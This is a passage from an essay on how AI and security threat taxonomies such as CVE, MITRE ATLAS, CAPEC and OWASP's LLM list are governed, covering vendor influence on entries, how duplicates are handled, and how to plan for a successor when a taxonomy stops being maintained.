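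AI is making duplicates and credit harder to manage. CVE's board has discussed a pilot that would let organisations that find flaws with advanced AI assign CVE numbers themselves. In August, the CVE Board (2026) set up a small group to review how the pilot should handle duplicates and credit. If two organisations' AI systems find the same flaw on the same day, each organisation may give it a number, and someone then has to merge the records and decide who gets credit.

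The CVE Board's minutes are a good model for taxonomy curators. They list attendees, often with their employers, and record decisions and next steps. In January, the board discussed how to handle a complaint when members have conflicts of interest. The plan was to remove those members from the case, give it to a small group without conflicts and tell the complainant the result. Curators could use the same procedure when a vendor proposes an entry for an attack that its product detects.

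### Whether vendors shape the entries

Critics charge that security companies use taxonomies to make their products look necessary. These companies do have many opportunities to influence the lists. Secure AI, whose members include CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Microsoft, helped add more than 45 of the roughly 155 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS. Zenity supplied most of the new entries in one release. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list, is also the chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam.

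Vendors' comments on the 2026 OWASP list also match what they sell. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, recommends that companies start with excessive agency and limit what a deceived agent can reach. The head of WitnessAI, a new gold sponsor, stresses the need for controls while an AI system is running.

These connections show a motive and an opportunity to distort entries, but not that anyone did so. Excessive agency rose to third place in a ranking that also used incident records, and Bargury says the experts and the records agreed most clearly on that risk. OWASP announced WitnessAI's sponsorship a month after publishing the list, so the sponsorship is unlikely to have raised any risk's ranking. Secure AI's members also include five banks and a hospital company, which have to pay for defences and gain little from an inflated list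 of threats.

Vendors reply that they see attacks first because they monitor thousands of customers' systems. This is plausible, and a registry that refused their proposals would learn about some attacks much later. But that doesn't make vendors the best judges of how broad each entry should be. A company whose product blocks malicious tool calls benefits from a separate entry for each kind of tool call, because each entry adds a tick to its coverage map.

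MITRE could test the charge with its own records. It would compare entries that vendors proposed with entries from everyone else, and count how many of each an unconnected organisation had reported in a real incident within two years:

S = confirmed entries / accepted entries

Suppose vendors contributed 40 entries and others confirmed 24 of them, so S, the confirmed share, is 60 per cent. Suppose also that S is 35 per cent for 40 entries from universities and users. This would support the vendors' claim that they see real attacks early. If the figures were reversed, MITRE would have reason to ask vendors for stronger evidence. The confirmations must come from unconnected organisations, or a vendor could confirm its own entry by publishing another report.

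This test can't detect missing entries. If no product can stop an attack, there may be nobody to argue for adding it, even if a company could prevent it by not giving an agent access to its payment system. Curators could look for such gaps by inviting proposals from incident responders and insurers, who deal with the damage, as well as from security vendors.

### What happens when a taxonomy stops

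The Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB), a free catalogue of software flaws, relied heavily on volunteers. It closed in April 2016, and its maintainers blamed a lack of industry support. A commercial database continued related work, but that was little help to people who had used the free one. Many CVE records cited OSVDB numbers as references. The numbers still identified the same flaws, but the links to the OSVDB entries stopped working.

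Updates to CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of common attack patterns, lapsed more quietly. Version 3.9 came out in January 2023, and MITRE released no new version in the following two years. The site stayed online and mappings to CAPEC still worked, so it is easy to miss how old they are. People often use CAPEC to connect types of software weakness to ATT&CK techniques, but a version from 2023 can't account for ATT&CK's reorganisation in 2026. A program could follow a working CAPEC link to a technique that MITRE has since revoked.

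OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10, which covers attacks on machine learning in general, appeared as a draft in 2023 and was still a draft two years later. OWASP's LLM list also began in 2023 and has since had three editions. Volunteers probably shifted their attention to language models along with the rest of the industry, although companies still use the image classifiers and fraud detectors that the machine learning list was meant to protect. That list's codes include the year, as in ML01:2023 for manipulated inputs, so readers can at least see how old a mapping is.

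OSVDB's users knew that their source had closed. But people who rely on a dormant taxonomy may not realize it is out of date, and can keep reporting full coverage of a list that omits several years of attacks, unless its curators put an expiry date on the last version.

### Arranging a successor in advance

An open licence gives others the right to continue a taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes most of its work under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy, change and republish it if they credit the source. If the team lost its funding, another university could continue the database without asking permission.

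A licence doesn't settle who may issue the next code. Suppose the curators of a registry stop work after technique T0130, and two volunteer groups each continue from the public data. One uses T0131 for a new way of poisoning an agent's memory, the other for theft of voice recordings. Both groups have followed the licence, but a mapping to T0131 now has two meanings. The original curators can avoid this by naming a successor before they stop, and by agreeing to transfer the web address, the trademark and the right to assign codes.

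The successor also needs a clear record of which codes are free. When an organisation loses its status as a CVE numbering authority, it returns its reserved but unused numbers, and the programme marks them as rejected, according to the CVE Board. A threat registry could similarly list its used, reserved and rejected codes with every release.

Old versions should be stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the taxonomy's budget, such as a university library or a public archive. Companies can also protect themselves by saving the full text and version of each entry they map to. OSVDB's users would have lost much less if they had kept the descriptions as well as the entry numbers.

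The agreement needs a trigger that doesn't require anyone to admit failure. For example, the successor could take over if the curators publish neither a release nor a notice for nine months. A reserve covering six months of costs would pay for the handover. A small team might build the reserve by setting aside part of each year's sponsorship, and sponsors who depend on the taxonomy have good reason to agree.
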